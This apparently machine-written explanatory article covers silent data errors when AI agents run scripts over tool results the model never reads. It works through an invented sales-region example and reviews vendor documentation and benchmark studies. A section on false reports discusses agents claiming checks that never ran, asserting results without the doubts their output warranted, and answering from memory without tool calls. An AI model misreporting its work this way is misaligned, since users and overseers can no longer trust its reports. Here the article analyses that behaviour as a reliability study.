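# Silent data errors when an agent's script processes tool results the model never reads

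## How programmatic tool calling works and what the model sees

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it perform operations such as looking up a record, searching the web or querying a database. Each such operation is a tool. In direct tool calling, the older method, the model requests each call itself and reads every result. In programmatic tool calling, which some vendors call code mode, the model writes a short program that makes the calls and processes the results, and then reads only what the program prints. This saves money and time, but when a tool returns bad data, the data may be processed only by a dozen lines of code, which the model often writes before it has seen any of the data.

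### Tools, context and scripts

A language model produces text, so a tool call begins as text. *Code Mode*, a 2025 post by Varda and Pai for the network company Cloudflare, uses a weather service as an example. When a user asks about Austin, Texas, the model writes a special marker, a small structured message with the tool's name and the city, and a closing marker. The surrounding software recognises the markers, stops the model, calls the weather service and gives the model the answer (93 degrees Fahrenheit, sunny) as further text. Whatever the service returns, including an error message, is the tool result.

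The context is the text a model can read when it produces its next output. It holds the user's request, the model's earlier output and, under direct calling, every tool result so far. Vendors charge for it by the token, a unit of text that may be a word, a syllable or a punctuation mark.

In these systems, a script is a short program that the model writes, usually in Python or JavaScript. It shows nothing of its work unless a line tells it to print. Printed text goes either to standard output, for ordinary results, or to standard error, for warnings and error messages. Together they make up the printout. When a script ends, it also returns a number called the return code, and by convention zero means that it finished normally. If the computer cannot carry out a line, for instance because the line reads a field that the data doesn't contain, the program raises an exception. It then stops and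 writes an error message to standard error, unless the model included instructions to catch the exception and carry on.

The host application, the developer's program, also takes part. It passes the user's request to the model, executes the tool calls and supplies their results.

### One call from start to finish

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the current documentation for its Claude models, gives the example of a request to find the five customers who brought in the most revenue last quarter. In it, the developer has described a database tool to the model and marked it as callable from code.

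1. The model writes a Python script that queries the database, converts the reply from plain text into a list of records, sorts the list by revenue and prints the first five entries.
2. Anthropic starts the script in a sandboxed container, a sealed-off computing environment. At the line that queries the database the script pauses, and the host application receives a request to run the query. A label on the request identifies the script it came from.
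3. The host application runs the query and sends back the records as text.
4. The script resumes where it paused and processes the records. If it reaches another tool call it pauses again, and the model does not run in between.
5. When the script ends, the model receives the printout and the return code, and goes on to write its answer.

In the worked example, standard output holds a single line listing five customers, from C1 at $45,000 down to C3 at $24,000. Standard error is empty and the return code is 0. The model answers that the top five brought in $167,500, with C1 in the lead. The sum is correct for the five printed figures, but the model can't tell from the printout whether they are the right five, because a query that returned only half the customers would have produced output of the same form. A second sample printout in the same documentation adds that the five came from 847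 records in total. If that number were 8, the model would have a reason to suspect missing data.

| | Direct tool calling | Programmatic tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Every tool result | Its own script, the printout and the return code |
| **Script** | No script exists | Every tool result |
| **Host application** | Every call and every tool result | Every call and tool result it handles, plus the script and the printout |

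With each tool result, the host application sends Anthropic the whole conversation so far. The message log therefore contains the customer records, in the same place as under direct calling, but Anthropic does not load them into the model's context. A developer who opens the log after a bad answer could well conclude, wrongly, that the model had the records in its context and misread them. The host application also cannot send the model a warning alongside the tool results, as it could under direct calling, because Anthropic rejects any reply that contains other text while a script is waiting.

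The host application may see less when a tool runs on Anthropic's own servers. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes a setting that drops the raw search results from the response once a script has consumed them. Anthropic says token use stays the same because the model reads the code's output and not the raw results. With the setting on, only the script reads the raw results.

In OpenAI's version, described in *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the model writes JavaScript, which pauses for the host application and resumes in much the same way. The environment has no console, so the script passes text or images to the model through dedicated commands. This text serves the same purpose as the printout. The output has a status of "completed" or "incomplete" instead of a return code.

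A model can look at some of the data before it writes a script. In *What is Codemode*, Ronacher (2026) writes about Pi, an agent program he helps develop, and reports that agents commonly examine 5 to 10 items of a tool's response and then write a script for the rest. This protects against a wrong guess about the return shape (the fields of a result, their types and their nesting), but it does little against a fault that first appears in a later item.

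### Why developers keep results out of context

The first reason to use programmatic tool calling is cost. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of finding which members of a 20-person team overspent their travel budget, when each person has 50 to 100 expense lines for the quarter. Under direct calling, more than 2,000 lines enter the context, the developer pays for all of them, and the model has to add them up itself. With programmatic calling, a script does the sums and prints only the names of the two or three people who overspent, which cuts about 200 kilobytes of expense data to one kilobyte.

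In the same example, the script saves time by making 20 calls in one go, which removes at least 19 returns to the model. Each return takes from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds. Anthropic also reports some gains in accuracy from its internal tests.

In a post on running code against outside services, Anthropic describes an agent that copies the transcript of a two-hour meeting from Google Drive into a sales database. With direct calling, the full transcript passes through the model twice, adding perhaps 50,000 tokens, and a longer document might not fit in the context. The model may also make mistakes when copying the text.

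The remaining reason is privacy, and here the purpose is to keep the model from seeing the data. In an example from the same post, a script transfers customers' email addresses and phone numbers from a spreadsheet to the sales database without putting them in the model's context. The agent sees only what the script logs or returns.

These reasons justify withholding most of the data, but not withholding a record count or a note that a call failed, which use few tokens and need not expose anything personal. Both companies also advise against the technique for some work. Anthropic considers it less useful where the model should reason about all the intermediate results. OpenAI says that if the developer does not know the return shape in advance, the tool should still be called directly "so the model can inspect the result".

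### History and availability

The idea of letting an agent act by writing code predates the products that use it. Cloudflare names CodeAct, a 2024 research project, as the inspiration for its Code Mode, which Varda and Pai presented in 2025. They turned tools from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools that Anthropic launched in November 2024, into an ordinary programming interface. The model then wrote code against that interface instead of being shown a list of tools. They argued that models have seen huge amounts of real code in training but only a small set of contrived tool calls. Anthropic's 2025 post on code execution with MCP cited Cloudflare's findings as similar to its own, and on November 24, 2025, Anthropic released programmatic tool calling as a beta feature.

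Anthropic now supports programmatic tool calling on Claude models from Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 onward, though Haiku 5.5 is the only one of the small Haiku models that has it. OpenAI offers the JavaScript equivalent described above. It is less clear whether Google supports it. The release notes for Google's Gemini interface from June 2025 to September 3, 2026 list no feature that lets a model's script call a developer's own tools. The closest entries cover requests that mix built-in and custom tools, and hosted agents that write and run code in a sandbox.

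The technique has also reached finished products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which gained an experimental Code Mode on November 12, 2026 that users have to turn on. InfoQ's *Claude Code Adds Experimental Code Mode to Orchestrate Tool Calls with JavaScript* (2026) describes scripts that chain and filter the agent's commands for running programs and for reading and editing files. Vonk (2026) points out in *Code Mode* that the user also sees less, because Claude Code now shows the script and the outcome instead of each step separately.

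In other systems, someone other than the user may make this choice. Cloudflare's *Admins can turn on Code Mode by default for MCP portal users* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators require Code Mode for every session, regardless of what the connecting program requests.

Developers are most likely to adopt programmatic tool calling without deciding to when they use web search. According to Anthropic's documentation, versions of the web search tool from February 2026 onward filter results with code by default. The model writes the code, and only the code's output enters the context. A developer who wants the model to read the results itself must set the tool to direct calling or use the older version, which doesn't filter and is still available. *Anthropic Server Tools*, the manual for connecting the widely used Symfony programming framework to Claude, shows that Symfony still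 selects the older version unless the developer asks for a newer one. Two applications that both offer "Claude with web search" may therefore differ in whether the model sees unfiltered results or only the code's output.

### Signalled failures, unsignalled failures and silent data errors

Another of Anthropic's sample scripts queries the database for each of five sales regions, adds up each region's revenue, and prints the name and total of the highest. Suppose West really had the highest revenue, but something goes wrong with its query.

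In a signalled failure, the result of the failed call shows that it failed. The reply for West might be "Error: Query timeout - table lock exceeded 30 seconds", which is Anthropic's example of a tool error. As written, the sample script would raise an exception when it tried to convert this text into records, and the model would see the error message in the printed output.

An unsignalled failure is a call that reports success but returns missing, truncated, stale or corrupted data. Suppose the query for West returns an empty list because the database has not finished loading the quarter's sales. The reply has the form of a valid result, and a script cannot treat every empty list as a fault because an empty list is often correct. Anthropic's web search tool, for example, returns an empty list when a search succeeds but matches nothing.

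A silent data error is a wrong or missing value that reaches the final answer with no sign of failure in the script's printed output. The sample script adds up West's empty list, gets zero, and prints East as the top region. Standard error is empty and the return code is 0, and the model tells the user that East led the quarter.

The script determines whether a failure in a tool result, signalled or unsignalled, becomes a silent data error in the answer. A line that checks each region for records would have exposed West's empty list, while a script that catches the timeout exception and substitutes zero turns a clearly labelled error into a silent one. Under direct calling, the model would have had West's empty list in its context beside four full ones and might have noticed it. Under programmatic calling, it could discover the empty list only by running another query, and nothing in the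 printout indicates that one is needed.

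## How a failed tool result can pass through a script unnoticed

When a tool fails under programmatic calling, the script receives the error in place of the data. The vendors' documentation is detailed enough to work out what a particular script would do next, and so which failures can go unnoticed, but it doesn't indicate how often this happens.

### How an error reaches the script

When Claude calls a tool directly, the developer can label a failure. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a field, `is_error`, that the host application sets to true alongside the error text. In its example, a weather service is down, and Claude reads the error text and tells the user it couldn't get the weather. If a call lacks a required detail, Claude corrects it and retries two or three times before apologising.

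Under programmatic calling, the error reaches the script as ordinary text. In Anthropic's example, a query timeout message appears unlabeled in the field that would otherwise hold the sales records. Anthropic adds only that Claude's code "can handle it appropriately". To do so, the code must distinguish error messages from data.

Many scripts have such a line by accident, the one that turns the reply into records. The reply is usually in JSON, a text format for structured data, and Python's converter raises an exception when the text is not valid JSON, according to the *json* page of the Python documentation.

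A script that works on plain text has no conversion step. Another of Anthropic's samples fetches a server's log, keeps every line that contains "ERROR" in capitals, and prints how many it found. Suppose the log service fails and returns the timeout message instead of the log. The message begins with "Error", which doesn't match "ERROR", so the script prints "Found 0 errors". The model receives what looks like evidence of a healthy server, although the script never received the log. The script raises no exception and contains no code for suppressing one.

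A call can also fail because the host application never answers. After about four minutes, the waiting call raises a timeout exception inside the script. In Anthropic's example of what the model then receives, standard output is empty, standard error holds the timeout message, and the return code is 0, even though a 2025 version of Anthropic's *code execution tool* documentation reserves 0 for success. Claude still receives the timeout message and, according to Anthropic, typically retries the call. But monitoring that checks only return codes would count the run as a success.

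Cloudflare gives the model an explicit status for each run (completed, paused or error), but a call inside the script can fail without raising an exception. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* explains that a script can run another, saved script, and if a service that the saved script needs is unavailable, the call returns an object with an error field. OpenClaw, an agent program with its own code mode, also passes errors to the script as plain data. Its documentation adds that oversized successful results "are truncated and remain successful".

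### Five scripts and one faulty region

The following example is invented, but its loop over five sales regions comes from Anthropic's documentation. The regions' revenues for the quarter are West $120,000, East $95,000, Central $80,000, North $140,000 and South $60,000. Five versions of the script each query the regions in that order and, like Anthropic's sample, print one line about the top region. If all goes well, the line is "Top region: North with $140,000 in revenue". In each version, something goes wrong with North alone.

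In the simplest case, North's query times out and the script passes the error message to the JSON converter. The converter raises an uncaught exception, and the script stops before it reaches South. The model receives an error message instead of an answer. The script loses three good totals, but the failure is obvious.

A model might well want to avoid that loss. In a script with 50 queries, a single timeout would discard every reply that came before it. So another version catches the exception and carries on:

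```python
totals = {}
for name in regions:
    try:
        reply = await query_database({"sql": sales_query(name)})
        totals[name] = sum(row["revenue"] for row in json.loads(reply))
    except Exception:
        totals[name] = 0
best = max(totals, key=totals.get)
print(f"Top region: {best} with ${totals[best]:,} in revenue")
```

Python runs the lines under "try". If one of them raises an exception, Python skips to the line under "except", which sets that region's total to 0, and the script moves on to the next region. North's total becomes 0, so West has the largest total and the script prints "Top region: West with $120,000 in revenue". The script writes nothing to standard error and its return code is 0.

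This is a swallowed exception, an error that the script catches but neither reports nor acts on. The *Errors and Exceptions* page of the Python documentation says that "except Exception" catches almost everything, so the handler above would also hide a misspelt variable name. The page recommends catching only the errors one expects and letting the rest through. Storing 0 does as much harm as the handler, because 0 is a possible revenue. If the script had stored None, Python's marker for a missing value, the comparison in the second-to-last line would have raised an error, because Python cannot rank None against a number.

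The next fault produces no error message. North's office has moved to a new sales system that calls the "revenue" field "net_revenue". The query returns every row with the right amount, but the script still looks for "revenue" and uses 0 if that field is missing. The Python Wiki explains that asking for a missing field by name in square brackets raises an exception, while the get() method can return a default value instead. With the default, North's rows add up to zero and West wins again.

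In JavaScript, which OpenAI and Cloudflare use, a script can continue past a missing field even without a default value. Reading the field gives "undefined" instead of raising an exception, and adding that to a number gives NaN ("not a number"). OpenAI's sample script compares a product's stock with the demand for it and outputs the stock, the demand and the shortage together, so the output would show signs of a missing stock figure. The stock would be absent and the shortage would appear as "null".

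Truncation errors are less clearly the script's fault. Suppose the database tool returns at most 100 rows per reply and adds no note when it omits some. North made 175 sales of $800 each, for a total of $140,000, and the other regions made fewer than 100 sales each. The script receives 100 well-formed rows for North, reads the right field and adds correctly, but its total is only $80,000, so West appears to have the highest sales.

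In the remaining version, North's query times out. The script sensibly catches the exception, adds North to a list of failed regions and leaves it out of the totals, but then prints only the winner. The list of failed regions was in the script's memory, and one more print statement would have shown it to the model.

| What the script does | North's total in the script | What the model sees | If the script printed every total |
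|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaves the parsing error uncaught** | None | An error message | The same error message |
| **Catches the exception and substitutes 0** | $0 | West, $120,000 | North at $0 |
| **Reads a renamed field with a default of 0** | $0 | West, $120,000 | North at $0 |
| **Adds up 100 of 175 rows** | $80,000 | West, $120,000 | North at $80,000, level with Central |
| **Records the failure but prints only the winner** | Left out | West, $120,000 | Four regions, North absent |

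Python's JSON converter also lets some damaged data through. According to the Python documentation, if a record contains the same field twice, the converter keeps the last value and raises no exception. It also accepts NaN, which the JSON standard does not allow. A single NaN among North's rows would turn North's whole total into NaN. Python treats any comparison between NaN and a number as false, so North could not overtake West and the script would print the same wrong line as before. If the NaN were in West's rows instead, the printout would read "Top region: West with $nan in revenue", because West comes first in the loop and no other region could overtake it. If West came later in the loop, the script would print another region and the NaN would not appear.

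### When a fault is visible

Four different faults produced the same line of text. Complete and correct records in which West really led with $120,000 would have produced it too, so the model cannot detect the faults. In general, a fault is invisible when valid data could plausibly have produced the same printout.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a printout can reveal:

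P(fault given printout) = P(printout given fault) × P(fault) ÷ [P(printout given fault) × P(fault) + P(printout given no fault) × P(no fault)]

Suppose the model should put the chance that North's reply is truncated at 5% before it sees any output. If the line about West is equally likely with and without truncation, the two conditional probabilities cancel, and the chance is still 5% after the model reads the output.

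Suppose the script also prints the number of rows it received for North, and that number is exactly 100. A reply cut off at 100 rows always has this count, while a complete reply would have it only by coincidence, say 1% of the time. By the formula, the probability that the reply was truncated is now 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 84%. A count of 87 would make the probability zero, since a truncated reply never has 87 rows.

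What counts as plausible also depends on background knowledge. Suppose a sales manager knows that North leads in nine quarters out of ten and West in the other. If truncation always puts West in the lead, a manager who put the chance of truncation at 5% would raise it to about 34% after seeing output that names only West as the winner. The model may have no record of earlier quarters, and so no grounds for the same suspicion. The person asking the question may therefore be better placed to spot the error than the model that wrote the script.

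The same reasoning applies to the last column of the table. A valid total of $0 is rare unless a sales region has just opened, so printing the total would usually expose the swallowed exception and the renamed field. Printing the truncated total of $80,000 would not expose the truncation, because Central's correct total is also $80,000. Printing more helps only if the additional output differs between faulty and valid data.

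Under direct calling, the model would have all 100 of North's rows in its context, and they might contain a clue. If the rows were in date order, for instance, the last one might be from the middle of August although the quarter ran to the end of September. But the model might not use the clue. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited an agent's use of 15 scientific databases and similar resources, mostly in biology. Their term "silent failure" means much the same as "unsignalled failure", and their example is a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports as "the records".

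Singh and colleagues confirmed 91 failures and traced most to the services and their surrounding software. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. The agent generally disclosed obvious failures, such as an unavailable service, but often did not disclose that results might be truncated. The researchers observed this qualitatively and did not measure a rate, and they chose test cases to target suspected faults. The audit did not test scripts that hide results from the model, but it suggests that some silent errors would remain if the agent went back to calling tools directly.

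### Many calls in one script

Programmatic tool calling is most attractive for tasks that need many calls, which are also the tasks where small fault rates add up. If each call independently has a 1% chance of a silent fault, a script with 5 calls has about a 5% chance of at least one. The chance rises to 18% with 20 calls and 63% with 100 calls (1 − 0.99^100).

Independence is a strong assumption. If one overloaded database caused all the faults, they would occur together, and in the extreme case a run would have either 100 faults or none. In that case, the chance of a damaged run would stay at 1%, but the damage would be far greater. It might also be easier to notice, since a report showing no sales in any region would be hard to believe.

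Not every fault produces a wrong answer, either. If a fault in the sales example had reduced the total for East or South instead of North, the script would still have correctly named North. Losing data from any region except the leader doesn't change which region has the highest total, but losing data from any region makes the company's total revenue wrong. The 63% is therefore the chance that some fault occurs, and the chance of a silent data error depends on the calculation that follows.

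### What recovery requires

To recover, a model has to notice that something went wrong, find the failed call, work out the cause, and repeat the work without doing damage. In the sales example, the model notices the problem only if the script doesn't catch the parsing error, and it must still find out which call failed and why.

When Python stops on an exception, it prints the line of code that failed but not the value the loop had reached. All five regions pass through the same line, so the model cannot identify North as the problem from the error report. The Python documentation shows how a script can avoid this by adding a note to each exception with the number of the iteration that raised it.

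The resulting error also makes the fault harder to diagnose. For the timeout text, the JSON converter reports "Expecting value: line 1 column 1 (char 0)", which gives the position of the problem but not the text. According to the Python documentation, the exception object keeps the full text in a separate attribute, but unless the script prints that attribute, the model never sees the words "table lock exceeded 30 seconds". It could easily conclude that the tool's return format had changed and rewrite the parsing code, when it only needed to wait and try again. The right fix depends on the fault. A retry may fix a timeout but won't restore a renamed field, and if a reply was truncated, the script needs to request the remaining rows.

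Retrying a script is harmless if it only reads data. Suppose instead that a script adds a $20 credit to each of 50 customer accounts and stops with an error at the 31st. If the script printed nothing before the error, the model receives an error message but no list of completed accounts. Rerunning the script from the beginning would leave the first 30 customers with $40 each. If the error was a timeout, the 31st account may also have been credited, because the host application may have added the credit but responded too late. Repeating that call could credit the customer twice, while skipping it could leave them with no credit.

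An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a balance to $20 is idempotent, but adding $20 is not. Anthropic lists operations that are safe to retry among those best suited to programmatic calling. OpenAI advises developers to make calls idempotent where possible, and to use direct calling by default for anything that writes data. Its suggested instructions to the model also limit retries and forbid repeating completed calls. The rule against repeating calls is useful only if the model, or the software around it, can find out which calls were completed.

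*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) turns these precautions into rules that software can check. Each tool comes with a declaration of its effects. A run is safe if the user has confirmed every destructive call, no non-idempotent write happens twice, and the agent reads the current state before each write that changes it. For the customer credits, the last rule would require the agent to read each account before adding a credit, which would also answer the question about the 31st.

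Cloudflare's software logs each call, marking it "executing" before it starts and "applied" once its result is recorded. When a script pauses for a user's approval and later resumes, the software reruns the code from the top, but calls already marked "applied" return their recorded results instead of running again. This protects only paused scripts, because a script that ended in an error cannot resume. The outcome the model receives can include an error message and console output, but the list of applied calls is in a separate record.

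The developer can also roll a run back. Cloudflare's software then undoes the applied calls in reverse order, but only those for which the developer has written an undo function. The other calls stay in effect, probably including any that sent an email. Cloudflare calls this compensation and distinguishes it from a database transaction, which takes effect as a whole or not at all. Other people may have changed the same data before the rollback.

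### Three kinds of false report

If the model tells the user that West had the highest revenue, that statement is false in all four silent cases. Whether it is also dishonest depends on what was in the model's context when it wrote the answer.

A model's wrong answer may be an honest mistake. In the clearest example, the truncated reply, the code was sound, the printout looked normal, and nothing suggested that 75 rows were missing. The model passed on the best information it had. A row count would have changed its answer, but training the model to be more truthful would not have.

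The model may also claim a check that never took place. If it says it "verified the figures for all five regions", the user will trust the result more, even though the model can see in its context that the script contains no verification. The claim would be false even if West really had won. Milder wording can also mislead. In Anthropic's sample answer about the top five customers, Claude writes that it has "analyzed the purchase history". This is fair, since its script did so, but a user could easily believe that Claude had looked at the purchases directly.

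Scoring the final answer cannot reveal false claims of this sort. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that extracts values from datasheets. The researchers set up 50 runs in which the agent lacked tools for either navigating the document or cross-checking the value, then put a correct value in the answer. A score based on the value alone flagged none of the runs. A detector that used the record of tool calls flagged all 50 and raised no false alarms on 207 other results with acceptable values. The detector was bound to flag all 50, because the researchers withheld exactly the tools it looks for.

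With programmatic calling, the record of tool calls may not be enough to show whether the model checked a result. A check can be one line of code that compares a row count with an expected number, which involves no tool call, so an auditor would have to read the script as well.

The remaining kind is an assertion that the model makes without qualification even though the script's output gives it good reason for doubt. The model doesn't have to know that the answer is wrong. If the script had printed a count of exactly 100 rows for North, for example, there would have been an 84% chance that the data was truncated, so the model would have had reason to qualify a statement that West led. A timeout message in standard error or a printed total of $0 for a large region would also be reason for doubt.

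All of these can involve fabrication, meaning an answer that gives a value the tool results do not support. The fabrication rate alone therefore does not show how much of the problem is dishonesty. Sorting the cases requires comparing the answer with what the model could read at the time, which is easier to establish than what it believed.

### Responsibility for what the script hid

It is harder to tell an honest mistake from a neglected doubt when the model wrote the code that removed the evidence. If its script replaces failed queries with 0, the model can still read that line when it writes its answer, and it can work out that the printout would look the same if a query had failed. Strictly, the output supports only the claim that West had the highest revenue among the regions whose queries succeeded.

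One can object that a model shouldn't have to warn users whenever its script could have hidden a failed tool result. The possibility of a hidden failure doesn't mean that one occurred, and if failures are rare, the answer is probably right. People rely on spreadsheets every day without listing the ways a formula might hide a missing entry. If a model attached such a warning to every answer, its users would soon learn to ignore warnings.

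The rarity of these failures is a better excuse for the missing caveat than for the code. The model chose to substitute 0, and it could have printed the name of the failed region using only a few tokens. This seems careless rather than dishonest, since the model misled the user without asserting anything it had specific reason to disbelieve. The criticism is strongest where the script had recorded North as failed and printed only the winner. It is weaker for the renamed field, where the model supplied the default but the tool's developer changed the field, perhaps without updating its description. For the truncated reply, most of the responsibility lies with whoever built a tool that drops rows without notice.

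The model's responsibility also grows with the stakes and the number of calls. At a 1% fault rate, trusting a script with five queries is reasonable when the user wants a rough ranking. With 100 queries, at least one fault is more likely than not, and a model that has suppressed all error messages should say so or run the queries again.

### What code does better

Direct calling can also produce silent errors, so it may not be more reliable overall. The model has to read North's 175 rows and add up the amounts itself, and it can skip a row, misread a digit or get the sum wrong. Anthropic says the model has to "eyeball" the data in this situation, which it calls slow and error-prone. In its internal tests of knowledge retrieval, accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% with programmatic calling. Anthropic does not report how either method performed when a tool returned bad data.

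Code can also check data more thoroughly than a reader can. A script can test each of 2,000 expense lines in the same way for a missing amount, a duplicate or a date outside the quarter. It can compare the number of rows with a total supplied by the database and stop if they differ. In the sales example, a test for exactly 100 rows would have caught the truncation every time, whereas a model reading the rows might never have counted them.

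However, a script can only run the checks that the model thought of when writing it. If the new sales system reported North's revenue in euros, every row would pass a test for missing values, but the total would still be wrong. A model reading the rows might notice the word "EUR" in a column it had no plan to examine. The choice between the two methods depends partly on which faults the tool produces. Code is better at catching known faults in large amounts of data, but a model reading the results might catch faults that nobody anticipated.

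## Benchmarks that compare scripts with direct tool calls

Several research groups have used benchmarks to compare scripts with direct tool calls. Scripts often score as well or better. But the tools in these tests almost always work, so the results are only indirect evidence of what happens when a tool fails. They do show how well models write code for data they haven't seen, and one study measured how often wrong answers came from code that crashed.

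### Making the right calls

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, covering 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models released between November 2024 and July 2026. Each model did 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, an established test of whether a model picks the right tools and arguments. It did them once with direct calls and once by writing a Python script. A task counted as correct only if every required call was present with the right arguments.

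Scripts matched or beat direct calling for 11 of the 14 models. The largest gain was 10.6 percentage points, for two versions of GPT-5.6. But the average over all 14 models was slightly lower with scripts, 77.0% against 78.6%, because three OpenAI models did much worse. GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%. All three wrote the characters "\n" where the script needed a real line break, and Python rejected the code.

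Patel and colleagues ended each run as soon as the script finished, so that both methods used the same number of model calls, and scored crashed scripts as zero. In a product, the model would receive the syntax error and could correct its script, so this scoring makes visible failures look worse than they would be in practice. The model also never read the output or wrote an answer for a user, so there is no answer to assess for honesty.

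The tools could not produce a silent data error either, because each was a stand-in that returned the arguments it received. For example, a call for the circumference of a circle with radius 7 returned the radius.

This matters most in the chaining test, which has 52 tasks where one call needs the result of another. One task is to find that circumference and then the perimeter of a square with sides of that length. In the sample run, the script called the circumference tool, ignored the result, calculated 2 × π × 7 itself and passed 43.98 to the next tool, which the scorer accepted. An error in the circumference tool's result would therefore not have affected the script. If the task had used an account balance instead, the model would have had no formula for calculating it.

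On chaining tasks, scripts scored better than direct calls for six models, worse for seven and the same for one. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 80.8% with direct calls to 96.2% with scripts. Patel and colleagues write that with scripts, all five Anthropic models matched or beat direct calling in every additional test, but their table shows Claude Haiku 4.5 falling from 88.5% to 73.1% on chains. They also report an 18.8-point advantage for scripts on chains of 12 or more calls, which they attribute to the extra model turn that direct calling needs for each link. If the direct calls also returned only their arguments, as the paper's description of the tools implies, the model didn't receive the results it needed, which may explain part of the gap.

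Scripts have a clearer advantage in fan-out, where a task needs many independent calls. Thirteen of the 14 models did at least as well with scripts on 32 tasks of 7 to 48 calls, though ten of them scored 100% either way. The difference appeared on tasks that needed more calls. When Claude Sonnet 5 called tools directly, it made every required call on tasks of up to 70 calls, but at 100 calls it always left some out, which loses records just as a truncated reply to a script does. Its scripts left out no calls.

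Some fan-out tasks also asked for a conclusion, such as which three countries have the largest populations. Models frequently answered correctly from memory without making the tool calls. Such an answer is a fabrication even when it is right, because no tool result supports it. Patel and colleagues noticed this and used the calls as their main measure. Scoring only the answer would have rewarded answering from memory, which would fail for anything the model could not have memorised, such as last quarter's sales.

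### Finishing tasks with results the model cannot read

In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) tested scripts on tasks that depend on what the tools return. Three open-weight models each attempted 119 tasks in a mock company with 42 tools for chat, billing, logs, inventory and similar functions. The tasks included chains of lookups, totals over logs or invoices, and actions that depend on a condition. Software judged success by checking the state of the mock company afterwards and ignored what the model wrote about its work.

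In the script condition, the model could look up tool descriptions, run up to three scripts per task and read only their final output. This resembles programmatic tool calling in real products, where the model can also correct a script after a visible error. Rai also fixed the main hypotheses and analysis before running the final tests, which made it harder to choose a flattering result afterwards.

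| Tasks completed out of 119 | Direct calls | Scripts, return shapes described | Scripts, return shapes not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 102 (85.7%) | 118 (99.2%) | 116 (97.5%) |
| **Gemma-4-26B** | 103 (86.6%) | 106 (89.1%) | 79 (66.4%) |
| **Nemotron-3-Nano** | 43 (36.1%) | 66 (55.5%) | 19 (16.0%) |

When return shapes were described, scripts raised success by 13.4 points for Qwen and 19.3 for Nemotron. Gemma's gain of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance. Scripts also used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than direct calls. Misreading data was not the only reason models did worse with direct calls. In Rai's earlier development runs, Nemotron failed several direct-calling tasks because long logs overflowed its context.

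The last column comes from another experiment on the same tasks. In the main test, each tool came with a handwritten description of its return shape. Rai removed these descriptions, so the model knew only that a tool would return a dictionary or a list, the two general containers Python uses for structured data. Gemma and Nemotron then did much worse with scripts than with direct calls, while Qwen's results hardly changed. Without the descriptions, a model writing a script has to guess the field names, and a wrong guess has the same effect as the renamed "revenue" field in the sales example.

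Removing the descriptions added 27 failures for Gemma and 47 for Nemotron. Rai's paper does not separate crashes from silent wrong results, so the number of silent failures is unknown. Rai has released the run records, which might allow someone to count them.

Token use suggests that at least some of the trouble was visible. Without the descriptions, Gemma used about 4,400 more tokens per task, Nemotron 6,100 more and Qwen 1,600 more. A silent failure wouldn't prompt extra work, so the models were probably responding to errors or odd output, or printing a sample of the data before relying on it. The extra tokens seem to have helped Qwen, which failed only two more tasks. That would count as recovery, but from missing information about a working tool.

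Rai's main score combines success with cost:

U = success − 0.01 × (tokens ÷ 1,000) − 0.002 × seconds

Success is scored as 1 or 0. A script that gives a wrong result without an error after 4,000 tokens and 4 seconds scores −0.048. If a script crashes and the model tries twice more before telling the user that it failed, after 12,000 tokens and 12 seconds, the score is −0.144. The measure suits the study's question about cost and speed, but tuning an agent to maximise it would reward quick, silent failures over slower ones that are reported to the user.

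The study's central hypothesis was that scripts would work better if a small model first chose which tools the agent could use. Over 238 tasks, adding this step raised success from 87.8% to 94.5% for Gemma and from 52.9% to 67.6% for Nemotron, and lowered it slightly for Qwen. None of the differences in the main score was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With this setup, the software could fall back on direct calls if the chosen tools were insufficient and a second attempt with scripts failed, which happened in 13.4% of Nemotron's runs in the main test. This fallback can help only if the scripts' failure is detected.

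The 119 tasks come from 21 templates, so they are less varied than their number suggests. The tools answered instantly, and Rai made them return faulty data only in a small, separate pilot with malicious text. The models are fairly small by current standards, and Rai turned off their extended reasoning. Qwen's results suggest that a more capable model depends less on return-shape descriptions, but the three models differ in other ways too.

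### Code that runs but gives a wrong answer

In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring silent errors. They collected real replies from six online services, covering hotels, car hire, flight seats, company filings and shoes, and prepared 1,298 questions about them. Fifteen models answered in two ways, either reading the reply and giving the answer or writing a Python function to extract it. The replies were intact, so any error came from the model, its code or the wording of the question.

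The better method depended on the type of question. Given a schema (a formal description of the reply's structure), Claude Sonnet 4 found single values correctly 95.7% of the time by reading the reply and 78.8% of the time with code. Code was more accurate for questions that required filtering (64.2% against 44.7%) and for totals and other calculations (78.4% against 56.5%). Reading also became less reliable as replies grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, with accuracy falling by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral Large.

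Kate and colleagues also varied what the model could see while it wrote the code. Every model was most accurate with the full reply. A shortened reply that kept one entry from each list was next best, and the schema alone was worst. Programmatic calling often resembles the schema-only condition, although an agent that inspects a few records first is closer to the shortened-reply condition.

The schema was not enough because it describes structure better than content. It might show that a price is text without showing that every price begins with "USD". A script comparing these prices as text would rank "USD 95" above "USD 120", because 9 comes after 1, and Python would raise no exception. Return-shape descriptions like Rai's could omit the same information if they list only fields and types.

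GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each got about a quarter of the questions wrong when they had both the full reply and the schema. In the researchers' overall figures, almost none of the two models' wrong answers came from code that failed to run. If the crash rate was as low in this condition, nearly all of these errors came from code that finished normally. Code from some weaker models crashed more often, which makes their failures easier to notice.

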